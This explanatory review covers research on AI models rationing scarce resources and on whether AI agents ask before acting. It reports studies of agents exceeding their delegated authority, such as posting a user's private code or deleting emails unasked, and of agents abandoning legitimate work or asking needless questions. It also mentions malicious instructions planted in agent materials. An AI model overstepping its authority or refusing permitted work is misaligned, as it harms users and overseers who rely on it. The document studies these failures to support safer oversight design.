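Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, measured a model's judgment of a patient separately from how it acts on that judgment. In their test case, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while patient B smoked, drank heavily or took drugs. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran each configuration through every version of the case in ten separate sessions.

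People and the models gave patient B nearly the same rating for responsibility for the habit, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But when the researchers asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, while models with extended reasoning chose A only 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%. In nearly all other cases, the models chose to decide at random.

The models judged allocation based on B's behaviour to be unfair, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged that B was responsible but set this aside for the sake of equal treatment. With extended reasoning, most models assigned B more blame, but their choices, if anything, shifted further towards a random draw.

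The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose patient B about a fifth of the time. The result was much the same when the researchers changed the treatment to lung-cancer care or a hip replacement.

This seems to contradict the finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom worked on both studies, tried the phrase "flip a coin" in their own test and found that the wording did not explain the difference. They attribute it to the cases instead. Their two patients differed only in the habit, which had no effect on how well the transplant would work, so a model that refused to count the habit had no other basis for choosing between them. In the earlier study, age or dependants usually gave the models another basis. The newer study also tested newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

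The models' answer is arguably the better one for a public service. A hospital following New York's guidelines would not consider how a patient became ill, and would also draw lots between these two. Hosseini and colleagues say there is no consensus that behaviour should count. But a rule might count it, perhaps by requiring a period without alcohol before a transplant. The experiment does not show whether models would follow such a rule or decide by their own standard of fairness.

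An AI model may also fail to choose at random when it decides to. In KillBench, models favoured some groups even though their answers described the picks as random, so a hospital that wants a lottery should have a separate program draw the number.

### Ranking homeless households

A rationing system often has to rank hundreds of people, and the ranking should not depend on which day someone runs the software. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Street-Level AI*, using records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The city had scored households with a questionnaire that covered topics such as health, housing history and time in jail. American policy is to prioritize the most vulnerable.

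The researchers asked two small language models to compare pairs of households and combined the answers into three separate rankings, of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They then repeated the whole process and measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Between two runs of the same model, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, so a family near the top of the list in one run could easily have been in the middle in the next.

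Agreement with the official scores was even lower, between −0.20 and 0.22. Unanswered questions were sometimes among the strongest influences on a household's rank, much as Stanford's residents had lost their vaccine points because their location was blank.

The official scores are a weak standard, though. Critics accuse them of bias, and they barely predicted which families and young people caseworkers helped. The two models were also very small, because the confidential records had to stay on the researchers' own computers. Current models might do much better.

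In a separate test with ten public pairs of households, the researchers tried eight models, including GPT-4. When given only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight gave the scarcer long-term housing to the household at lower risk. The official policy gives it to the household at higher risk, though the models' choice is defensible because the lower-risk household may be more likely to stay housed. The prompt explained the services but not whom they were for, so the models applied a priority that it had not given them.

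In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on the same households and on 500 emergency-department patients. This time the prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason. Two runs of the same model now put 93% to 97% of pairs in the same order. One of the models was Llama 3 8B, whose runs had hardly agreed in the first study. The clearer definition probably helped, but the researchers also set the models to vary their answers very little, so it is hard to say how much the definition contributed.

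Even 93% consistency between runs leaves many arbitrary results. There are 52,650 possible pairs among 325 adults, so the two people in about 3,900 pairs would swap places from one run to the next.

A ranking can also be stable and still rest on contradictions. Suppose a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Ana. No order fits all three answers, so whatever method turns them into a list has to overrule one. The researchers counted these circles with a standard measure,

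ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

where T is the number of circular triples and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. A value of 1 means no contradictions, and a model that answered at random would score about 0. The three models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, which means that roughly 2% to 5% of all triples were circular. The Qwen model gave the most stable rankings and the most contradictions, while Llama gave the fewest contradictions.

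A hospital can run this check cheaply before it relies on a model. Thirty past cases make 435 pairs, enough to estimate how often the model contradicts itself. But the check can't detect bias, because a model that always put one group last would pass. The study also did not compare the new rankings with the official scores, so the rankings may be consistent but still wrong.

### What drives errors in emergency triage

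A model can also correctly identify which patient is sicker and still make the wrong decision. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care for only 48% of clear emergencies and for about 10% of other patients, who didn't need it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused the cases from that test to find out why such errors happen. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, on 576 versions of the cases in the main analysis and 1,248 in a wider one.

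The researchers asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. The models were good at estimating the likelihood. Given one emergency and one non-emergency from the main set, the four highlighted models rated the emergency as more likely to need emergency care 95% to 99% of the time. Much of the difference in their advice came from how they weighed missed emergencies against false alarms.

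If missing an emergency is k times as bad as a needless referral, the best policy is to refer any patient whose chance of an emergency is above

1 / (k + 1)

The threshold is about 9% when k is 10 and 50% when k is 1. A patient with a 20% chance of an emergency should therefore go to hospital under the first weighting and stay at home under the second, although the diagnosis is the same.

Yamin and colleagues compared each model's estimates with its advice to work out the k it used when nobody had specified one. The values varied widely between models and changed with the level of reasoning. Stating a value usually moved the advice in the right direction. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies in the main set with no increase in needless referrals. The Claude models' advice changed less than the instruction required,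 and the advice of some small models without reasoning hardly changed.

The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because that version was no longer available and its instructions were never public. They instead used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. The weighting they inferred did not explain all of its missed emergencies.

Every needless hospital referral takes up staff and space that another patient may need, even though a referral isn't itself rationing. A crowded city hospital and a half-empty rural one could reasonably choose different values of k. If they don't specify a value, the model's developer in effect chooses it for them.

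### Power and water

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a language model decides which households or districts lose power or water, though some come close. In *FLARE* (2026), language models restore power to customers after a fault, and the test scores them on undelivered energy, using weights the researchers set. A physics check rejected 15,706 of the models' proposed actions, 15,142 of which would have been unsafe. This result is a strong argument for such a check, at least with the fairly small models tested, but it doesn't show whom the models would favour.

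*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated house during an outage. One agent switched off the fridge as "non-critical", which could be a serious mistake if someone keeps insulin in it. However, the agents chose between appliances, not between people.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) simulated a shortage with two groups of customers, one of which had medical or accessibility needs. The controller, an ordinary cost-minimising program, put 65% of the cuts on that group. A rule that took over when the gap between the groups grew too wide reduced this share to 19% without changing the total cuts. The data were invented and the designers had built the bias into the controller's costs, so the result mainly shows that such a rule can work.

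*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) used language models to help simulate farmers along a river, and compared the results with allocation by a central authority. It did not test how a model would ration water itself. Applying the medical experiments to a grid or a reservoir therefore means assuming that models would choose in a similar way there. That assumption is reasonable for ties and vague rules, where the same model would face a similar choice, but weaker for decisions that depend mostly on engineering.

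### Ties, gaps and the four decisions

The experiments are a strong reason not to let a model's default preferences set the order of priority. Models disagree with one another about age, drinking, dependants and risk, so a utility that changed its supplier could change who goes without service, without any public decision. Training a model to copy popular opinion would not solve this, because the model would also copy views that a legislature might want to forbid. None of these studies asked a strong model to draft a priority order for a public body to debate, and nothing in them counts against doing so.

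None of them tested declaring an emergency either, but the triage results apply fairly well, because declaring one also means weighing missed emergencies against false alarms. A water board that thinks an undeclared shortage is ten times as bad as needless restrictions should act whenever a forecast puts the risk above about 9%. The board should choose that number and write it down before it uses an AI forecast.

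A model is better suited to applying a priority order that defines its terms. If the rule is a formula, ordinary software can do the arithmetic, and the language model can be limited to reading the documents that supply the numbers. If the model has to rank people itself, the operator should run it twice on past cases and compare the rankings.

When the rationing rule treats two people or two circuits as equal, a random-number generator can choose between them and record the draw, so the model's judgement isn't needed. A model asked to break the tie may base its choice on nationality, a missing phone number or something nobody has thought to test.

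Gaps in a rule are harder because someone has to use judgement. A public body can narrow the gap by listing the traits that must never count and removing them from the records the model sees. In the remaining cases, the model has to notice that the rule is unclear and escalate. The software's answer format must include an option to escalate, since several models that refused to choose between people when answering in prose named someone when the format called for a name.

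## Whether AI agents ask before acting, and how they can be trained to

A model that can escalate a decision may still not do so. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents check with a person before acting, but they have tested office work such as email, calendars and files, so their percentages don't predict how often agents would check in a control room. The mistake is similar in both settings, though, because an agent exceeds its delegated authority whether it deletes emails when its user only wanted suggestions or skips a listed circuit because it thinks the list is wrong.

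### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission is different from asking for a fact, because an agent may know which clinic is on a circuit and still have no authority to keep its power on.

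Most of the scenarios belong to 48 sets of paired cases. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar change both times, but one user has asked it to move the meeting and the other only wants to know about conflicts. In another, the agent either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Each model went through every scenario five times.

| What changes within the pair | Effect on how often the models acted |
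|---|---|
| The user did not ask for the action | 78 to 100 percentage points less often |
| Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 points less often |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points less often |
| Other people will see the result | Between 17 points less often and 2 points more often |

The models were stricter about actions the user had not asked for than the three computer-science students who labelled the same scenarios. The share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% when the user had asked for the action to 53% when the user had not. The figures for cost and reversibility are rougher, because 13 of those 24 pairs also differed in some other way.

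When the models had to act, they stopped to ask at the limits of their instructions less often than these answers suggest. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with 15 simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

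The experiment can't show what caused the drop. In the second setting the models saw no proposed action, answered in a different format and got no reminder that permission might be an issue, and any of these could explain it. If a supplier's model answers "ask the dispatcher" on a questionnaire, that is only weak evidence that it will ask once it can operate switches, so the utility should test it on a simulated grid.

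Questionnaire scores can also depend on the format of the questions. When Pochampally put the same questions in five equivalent formats, the rate of acting varied by 4 points for the steadiest model and by more than 52 for the least steady. Agreement with human labels can mislead too. A crude rule that looked for risky words matched the students' labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

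### Written limits and general instructions

Models do much better when someone has written down what they may do. Pochampally tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 96 cases with an explicit rule and all the relevant facts. One rule let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot.

The three models' balanced accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%. This measure averages accuracy on cases where the rule allows the action and cases where it requires approval, so a model can't score well by always acting or always asking. No model tried an action that the rule reserved for the user, and the few errors were all unnecessary questions. The three models included Flash-Lite, which had almost stopped asking when its instructions were ambiguous.

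A separate study gave models from five families a standing policy that required approval. The models acted without that approval in 2 of 600 cases. In 268 cases where the user refused permission, no model went ahead.

In the ambiguous scenarios, models differed in how much authority they inferred the user meant to give. An explicit rule removes most of this ambiguity. If a utility tells its software to "use good judgement about vulnerable customers", the software has to decide who is vulnerable and how far to go for them. The utility could instead write: "Skip a listed circuit if the city's register shows an open shelter on it, unless the remaining circuits can't supply the ordered cut. In any other case, ask the dispatcher." This rule has the same logical form as the calendar rule, which the models followed almost perfectly.

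The 97% result still doesn't justify expecting the same in a blackout. The test supplied every fact, but a real register may be out of date, and a model that applies a rule perfectly to false information can make the wrong decision. Pochampally also tested only three models this way, on short invented tasks.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents inside companies, provides some support from other office work. Some agents ran into access restrictions on their first step, and others abandoned legitimate work. Listing the checks they had to make largely fixed both failures. But the controlled experiments were small, and only one of the four gains from a checklist remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

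### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, AI agents have treated routine instructions as broader permission than users intended. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and uses them to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task specifies what would complete it and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's private code there.

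The test environment left forbidden actions possible, since an agent can be able to do something without having permission. Every task had a permitted way to finish. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that overreached.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Across these 24 combinations and 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks come from cases where an agent had already gone wrong, so agents probably overstep less often in everyday work. But the test counted only the forbidden actions that the researchers had listed in advance, so it may have missed others.

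More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In paired cases, ordinary pressures in the task led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in their materials did (23.5% versus 17.6%). This is a concern for utilities because ordinary pressure is greatest in a shortage, when an agent can overstep without any attacker.

Agents also overstepped about as often when the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. A utility therefore can't count on high stakes to make an agent hold back. It also can't judge an agent only by the harm it causes, because more than a third of the violations in the whole test came from tasks without any direct harm.

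Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning level and type of work. It does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, since some tasks may make agents both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Still, asking plausibly helped, because the simulated user turned down bad proposals.

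### When a question is worth the wait

Asking takes time, and in a shortage someone may suffer while the software waits. One way to weigh this is to escalate if

q × H > D(t)

where q is the chance that the authorised person would choose differently from the software, H is the harm of making the wrong choice, and D(t) is the harm of waiting t minutes for an answer. If the software acts at once, the expected harm is q × H. If it asks, the person corrects any mistake and the only harm comes from the delay.

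Suppose the software is about to cut a circuit that might now feed a shelter. It estimates a 10% chance that the dispatcher would spare the circuit (q = 0.1). A wrong cut would do 50 units of harm, and each minute of waiting does 1 unit. The expected harm of acting without asking is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, so asking does less expected harm if the answer comes in under five minutes.

The harm of waiting, D, differs greatly between services. On a collapsing grid, D becomes enormous within seconds, while a day's delay in a drought does so little harm that even a small doubt justifies asking the water board. A temporary measure can also reduce D, as the ten-minute cut to district B did in the earlier example of the school that took in nursing-home patients.

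A dispatcher may not answer. If the chance of an answer before the deadline is a, and the software otherwise goes ahead with its own choice, asking is worthwhile only if a × q × H exceeds the expected harm from waiting. In the example, a dispatcher who answers half the time reduces the benefit from 5 units to 2.5. Questions also form a queue, so later ones wait longer. Adding a second dispatcher therefore makes it worthwhile for the software to ask more often.

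The public body that sets the order of priority should also choose how to measure H and D, because a unit of harm might mean money, hours without power or danger to life. The software has to estimate q, which is risky because a model that has misread its instructions may still have high confidence in its choice. A utility can check the estimates in drills by comparing them with how often dispatchers choose differently from the software.

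A more basic problem is that the formula counts only outcomes. If the software became so good at predicting dispatchers that q fell to 1%, asking would justify a delay of at most half a minute, and the software would hardly ever ask. It would usually be right, but it would have taken over the dispatcher's job without anyone's agreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The user lost nothing important, because the emails were only promotions, but the agent had no authority to delete them.

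The formula should therefore be used only for doubts about decisions delegated to the software, such as whether a school full of patients counts as a home with medical devices. If a decision belongs to someone else, the software should escalate it however small q is, and follow the fallback rule if nobody answers.

### Learning to defer

Developers can train a model to decide when to hand a case to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which a lot of later work builds on, describes a system with a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that assigns each case to the classifier or a human expert. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. For example, a classifier whose answer is 80% likely to be right should defer to a doctor who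 is right 90% of the time on similar cases, but not to one who is right 70% of the time.

Earlier methods gave deferral a fixed penalty, so the model deferred whenever its confidence was too low, no matter who the expert was. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule for when to defer together, on past cases that include the expert's decisions. The classifier can then concentrate on cases where the expert is weak and leave the rest to the expert. The expert may also have information the model lacks, for example when a dispatcher has just spoken to a hospital.

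Their method can also add a penalty for each question. If the right answer is defined as whatever the authorised person would choose, that person is always right, and the method gives nearly the same rule as the formula above: defer if q is greater than D(t) divided by H.

But if the right answer means the best outcome, such as the fewest deaths, the method is a poor guide to public authority. A model would defer less as it improved, and would stop deferring once it was better than every expert on every case. A water board's right to set restrictions doesn't depend on whether it sets them better than a model would.

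Rationing also provides little training data, because a utility may order large cuts only once in a decade. Drills can supply more examples, though people may choose differently when nobody will actually lose power. Staff also change, so a model trained on one dispatcher's decisions may misjudge what the next one would decide. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

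### Rewarding the right questions

Language-model agents often learn when to ask through reinforcement learning. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, uses a simple set of scores in which c is the penalty for interrupting the person.

| | The question was needed | The question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| The robot does not ask | −1 | 1 |

These scores determine how sure the robot must be that a question is needed before it asks. If p is the chance of this, asking earns p − c on average and staying silent earns 1 − 2p. Asking is therefore better when p is above (1 + c) / 3. If c is 0.2, the robot should ask only if there is more than a 40% chance that it needs to.

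A threshold of 40% might suit a household robot but would be reckless for software that might cut off a dialysis clinic. If the penalty for a missed question were −10 instead of −1, the threshold would fall to 10%. A utility that buys a model trained this way should ask what penalties the developer used, because they reflect a judgement about how much harm justifies an interruption.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains agents on database and programming tasks that lack some necessary information. A question about a real gap adds 0.3 to the agent's reward, and an irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. On these scores alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a gap. The agent also gets a reward at the end for the share of gaps it asked about, which encourages it to ask more.

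*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards each question for how much it helps the agent reach the correct answer. Another term in the reward depends on whether the agent chose to ask and whether the request was ambiguous. This should discourage unnecessary questions, but it is designed for cases where the agent lacks information. An agent that already knows everything about a circuit may learn nothing from asking permission to skip it, so this kind of reward could teach it not to ask. Anyone training software for rationing would need to reward requests for permission separately.

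The simulated user in that study also has a precisely defined goal. A real dispatcher may be on the phone, give a partial answer or be unsure who has the authority to decide. Training for a control room should include these cases and ones where nobody answers and the agent has to follow the fallback rule.

### Too many questions

Training an agent to ask questions can make it ask too many. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam language model began asking needless questions in unrelated conversations after it was trained on tasks with a simulated user, some of which required follow-up questions. Its developers reduced the problem by penalizing unnecessary follow-ups and requests for clarification made in place of an answer. Such penalties could also suppress useful questions, so a utility should retest a model after its developer has trained it to ask fewer.

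The models in DelegationBench made both kinds of mistake, acting in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have held back and holding back in 19% to 29% of those where most would have acted. If the second rate carried over to an emergency with 200 routine switching steps, the dispatcher would face about 40 to 60 needless interruptions. Questions are useful only if the dispatcher answers them carefully, which becomes harder with each interruption.

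PACT deals with this by limiting how many questions the robot may ask in a day. A fixed limit would suit a grid badly, because the software would run out of questions on the worst day of the year. Asking questions at quieter times would be better. If a utility expects a shortage tomorrow evening, its software can go through the whole circuit list this afternoon and ask about the doubtful cases together. During the emergency, it would ask only about what had changed.

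The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts after getting approval. In DelegationBench, Pochampally gave the same approval whenever an agent stopped to ask. Agents went on to act 97.5% of the time after asking a plain yes-or-no question about permission, but only 65% after offering a choice and 33% after asking about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer those questions. In the study of standing policies, some models asked again after getting approval, which could use up a whole five-minute deadline. It would be better for the agent to name one circuit, say what it would cut instead and explain what will happen if nobody answers.

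### Training on written principles

Developers also write down in ordinary language how they want a model to behave, then train it to follow the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. In a method it published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

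OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a rule, "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", that neither OpenAI's customers nor their users can override. The agreed scope should define what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model must stay within that scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest ("No exceptions apply"), and so must any agents it passes work to. The *Model Spec* also warns that asking for too many trivial confirmations could lead people to approve everything automatically. OpenAI introduced the rule in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to it through August 2026.

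This is close to what a rationing system needs, because it means a good outcome doesn't excuse an unauthorised choice. But it is a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, exceeded its authority in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests, depending on the harness.

Some of the principles also fit public utilities awkwardly. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. These rules suit an agent that books flights, but software that stops in the middle of rotating outages leaves whoever is disconnected at that moment without power and may let the grid collapse. A utility has to decide beforehand what happens when the model stops,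 for example that an ordinary program takes over the rotation.

The rule also depends on what the user or developer approves, and they may approve something the law doesn't let them approve. A dispatcher could tell the model to reorder the whole list, and the model might treat this as a valid extension of its scope. The utility, as the developer, should therefore specify in its instructions to the model who may approve each kind of change, since those instructions take precedence over a user's.

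Residents have no authority over the model in this scheme. If one of them emails that a neighbour will die without power, the model should treat the message as information, not an instruction. OpenAI uses the claim that thousands of people will die as an example of an argument that should not change how a model interprets its rules. This protects the model from manipulation, but in a blackout the claim may be true, so the model needs a quick way to pass such messages to someone who can act on them.

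OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says agents are also expected to fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects. In rationing, a missing detail may be which of two streets loses power, so the utility should specify which details the software may fill in.

### Commands the AI cannot issue alone

Training makes an agent less likely to exceed its authority, but the surrounding software can make some violations impossible by blocking a command unless an authorised person has also approved it. This limit works the same way however the model behaves, including after an update, and a regulator can inspect it before a shortage.

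Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a system made up of the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in and whoever delegates authority to it. They argue that a test score can't be credited to the model alone, because changing the surrounding software can change the agent's behavior. They suggest that a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures, behind interlocks that block unsafe steps, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted network access. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a more flexible limit for office agents, a check that compares each command with the task the user set and asks the user for permission if the command goes beyond that task.

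A utility could divide its commands according to the four decisions:

| Decision | What the AI may do alone | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the order | Draft changes and show who would lose power | Putting a new list or new weights into use |
| Declaring the emergency | Warn staff and prepare the declaration | Issuing it |
| Applying the order | Disconnect the next listed circuits, up to the amount ordered | Cutting more than the amount ordered |
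| Departing from it | Flag a problem and propose another circuit | Skipping a listed circuit, except in cases the rule already covers |

The limits have to cover every way of achieving the same result. An AI that cannot skip a circuit might still be able to put it last, and the emergency could end before its turn came. Designers should therefore restrict the AI from changing when a circuit's turn comes, as well as from removing it from the list. The AI must also be unable to change the limits or approve its own requests, directly or through another agent.

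A limit of this kind can't make an AI notice that a school has taken in patients, or tell anyone about it. That still requires a model with good deference, meaning one that stays within its authority and escalates decisions beyond it. The limit also doesn't ensure that permitted choices are fair. An AI that could pick freely among the unprotected circuits might cut off the same district every night without needing approval.

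Requiring approval can also cause harm. If the AI needs a dispatcher's consent to skip a circuit that serves a clinic, and the dispatcher doesn't answer, the clinic will lose power. The utility can reduce this risk by authorizing a second person to approve, or by letting the AI postpone a doubtful cut once, for ten minutes, while it cuts another circuit and keeps calling.

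## Surveys and experiments on the people who would decide

Requiring a dispatcher's approval protects a clinic only if the dispatcher has the time and knowledge to spot a bad request. It also assumes that the public wants a person to decide. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in medicine and rarely during a real shortage.

### Maryland's ventilator forums

Before Maryland had a plan for rationing ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic, researchers asked residents what it should contain. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums that 324 people attended between 2012 and 2014. The researchers recruited members of the public through newspaper and radio advertisements, flyers, Craigslist and community groups, and gave each a gift card worth $50 to $100. Health and disaster workers met separately so that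 their expertise would not sway everyone else.

Participants discussed six principles in groups of five to nine, then questioned a panel of experts whom the organisers had told to keep to facts. At the end of the day, participants completed a survey on how often each principle should guide decisions. The table shows their answers, except for "sometimes", which accounts for the remainder.

| Principle | Often or always | Never or rarely |
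|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 71% | 8% |
| Likely to live longest after recovery | 56% | 16% |
| Of particular value to others in a pandemic | 48% | 21% |
| Has lived through fewer stages of life | 30% | 28% |
| First come, first served | 21% | 48% |
| Lottery | 4% | 82% |

Participants clearly disliked lotteries, but the survey had no question about ties. Someone who objects to drawing lots among all patients may still accept a draw between two who are equally likely to survive, which is how New York uses lotteries.

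Participants also had to say whether doctors should ever reassign a ventilator when both the patient using it and the patient waiting for it would die without it. About half of those who answered both before and after the discussion changed their answer, though Biddison and colleagues do not report which way most of them moved. By the end, 63% said yes, 22% said no and the rest were unsure. An opinion poll would have recorded only the first answers. Discussion doesn't always make people surer. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* describes Canadian town halls on the same subject, where one participant was surprised at "how completely confused I am now".

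Groups also differed in ways that a model trained on the average answer would hide. Asked which principle to use first, 55% of the health and disaster workers chose favouring those expected to live longest after recovery, compared with 29% of the public. Black participants had about a third of white participants' odds of wanting that principle used often or always, and more than twice their odds of favouring first come, first served. This may be because a rule based on life expectancy counts against people with chronic illnesses, which are more common among Black Americans. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the researchers held similar forums in Central Texas, participants spoke more readily about family.

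The Maryland participants were volunteers who could spare half a day, and 63% of the members of the public had a degree, so they are a poor sample for estimating what the whole state thinks. The forums are better evidence of what people ask for once they understand the problem. Both the public and the health workers wanted the rules to be public and settled before a crisis. Many participants also feared that doctors would be biased, and some health workers preferred "hard numbers" to value judgements at the bedside. This supports having someone other than the treating doctor apply a fixed order of priority. Software could do that, although nobody asked the participants about software.

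### Whether people accept a machine's decision

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people about decisions made by machines. In one scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants read that either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp had decided to operate, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that doctor or system to make the choice.

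When the child died, the doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91. In a separate experiment in which the child recovered, the doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71. The computer scored no higher when the child recovered than the doctor did when the child died, although the descriptions of the doctor and computer differed slightly between the experiments. Participants thought the computer was less able to think and feel than the doctor, and this difference statistically explained much of their aversion to the computer. Giving the computer an expressive voice did not make its decisions more acceptable.

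People were much happier for the computer to advise than to decide alone. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 4 wanted the computer alone to decide.

A better record also made people more willing to accept the computer, but only when they could compare it directly with a doctor. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, and the other 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions failed five times as often. When separate groups each judged only one decider, the success rate made no detectable difference. A utility could therefore greatly influence the answer by choosing how to put the question.

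These participants were online workers in the United States and Canada who earned 20 or 30 cents for most of the surveys. They answered before capable language models existed, and people tend to accept computers more readily in jobs they have already seen computers do, so attitudes may have changed a good deal since. The scenario also had only one patient, so nobody else had to give up a bed for the child's operation.

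A survey cannot settle who has the authority to ration, however well it is designed. A water board can use one to learn whether residents would trust a machine's forecasts, or how angry they would be if a machine cut them off. But most of the people who answer would not be cut off in the next shortage, and they can't consent on behalf of the district that would be. Public dislike of machines also does not make it unlawful for a legislature to delegate a narrow task to one.

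Maryland's later rules show that a plan may have to depart from what a majority prefers. Under the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), hospitals consider a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive but not how long the patient would live afterwards, although 56% of forum participants wanted length of survival considered often or always. The network had revised the plan with groups representing older and disabled people to reduce its potential harm to them. Hospitals draw lots only when two patients remain tied after scoring and a further clinical review.

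### When people follow wrong advice

If the public wants a person to make the final decision, that person must be able to tell good advice from bad. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

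| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this gap arose because right suggestions helped radiologists as well as wrong ones misleading them. Still, even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. After the first ten images, the system was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a product a hospital would knowingly buy. Rarer mistakes might be harder to catch, because radiologists would have less reason to check.

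*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a second experiment, with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. A dispatcher who reads a fluent explanation of why circuit 12 should be shut off may therefore be at least as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as one who sees no explanation.

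People can also fail to act because the software did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error. Such errors matter most when people must decide whether to declare an emergency or depart from the rule. If software warns operators about most shelters, they may stop looking for the ones it misses.

Supervision can work, though. In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they usually caught these, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. But a cardiologist assessing one patient has far more information than a dispatcher who must approve 20 circuits in under a minute.

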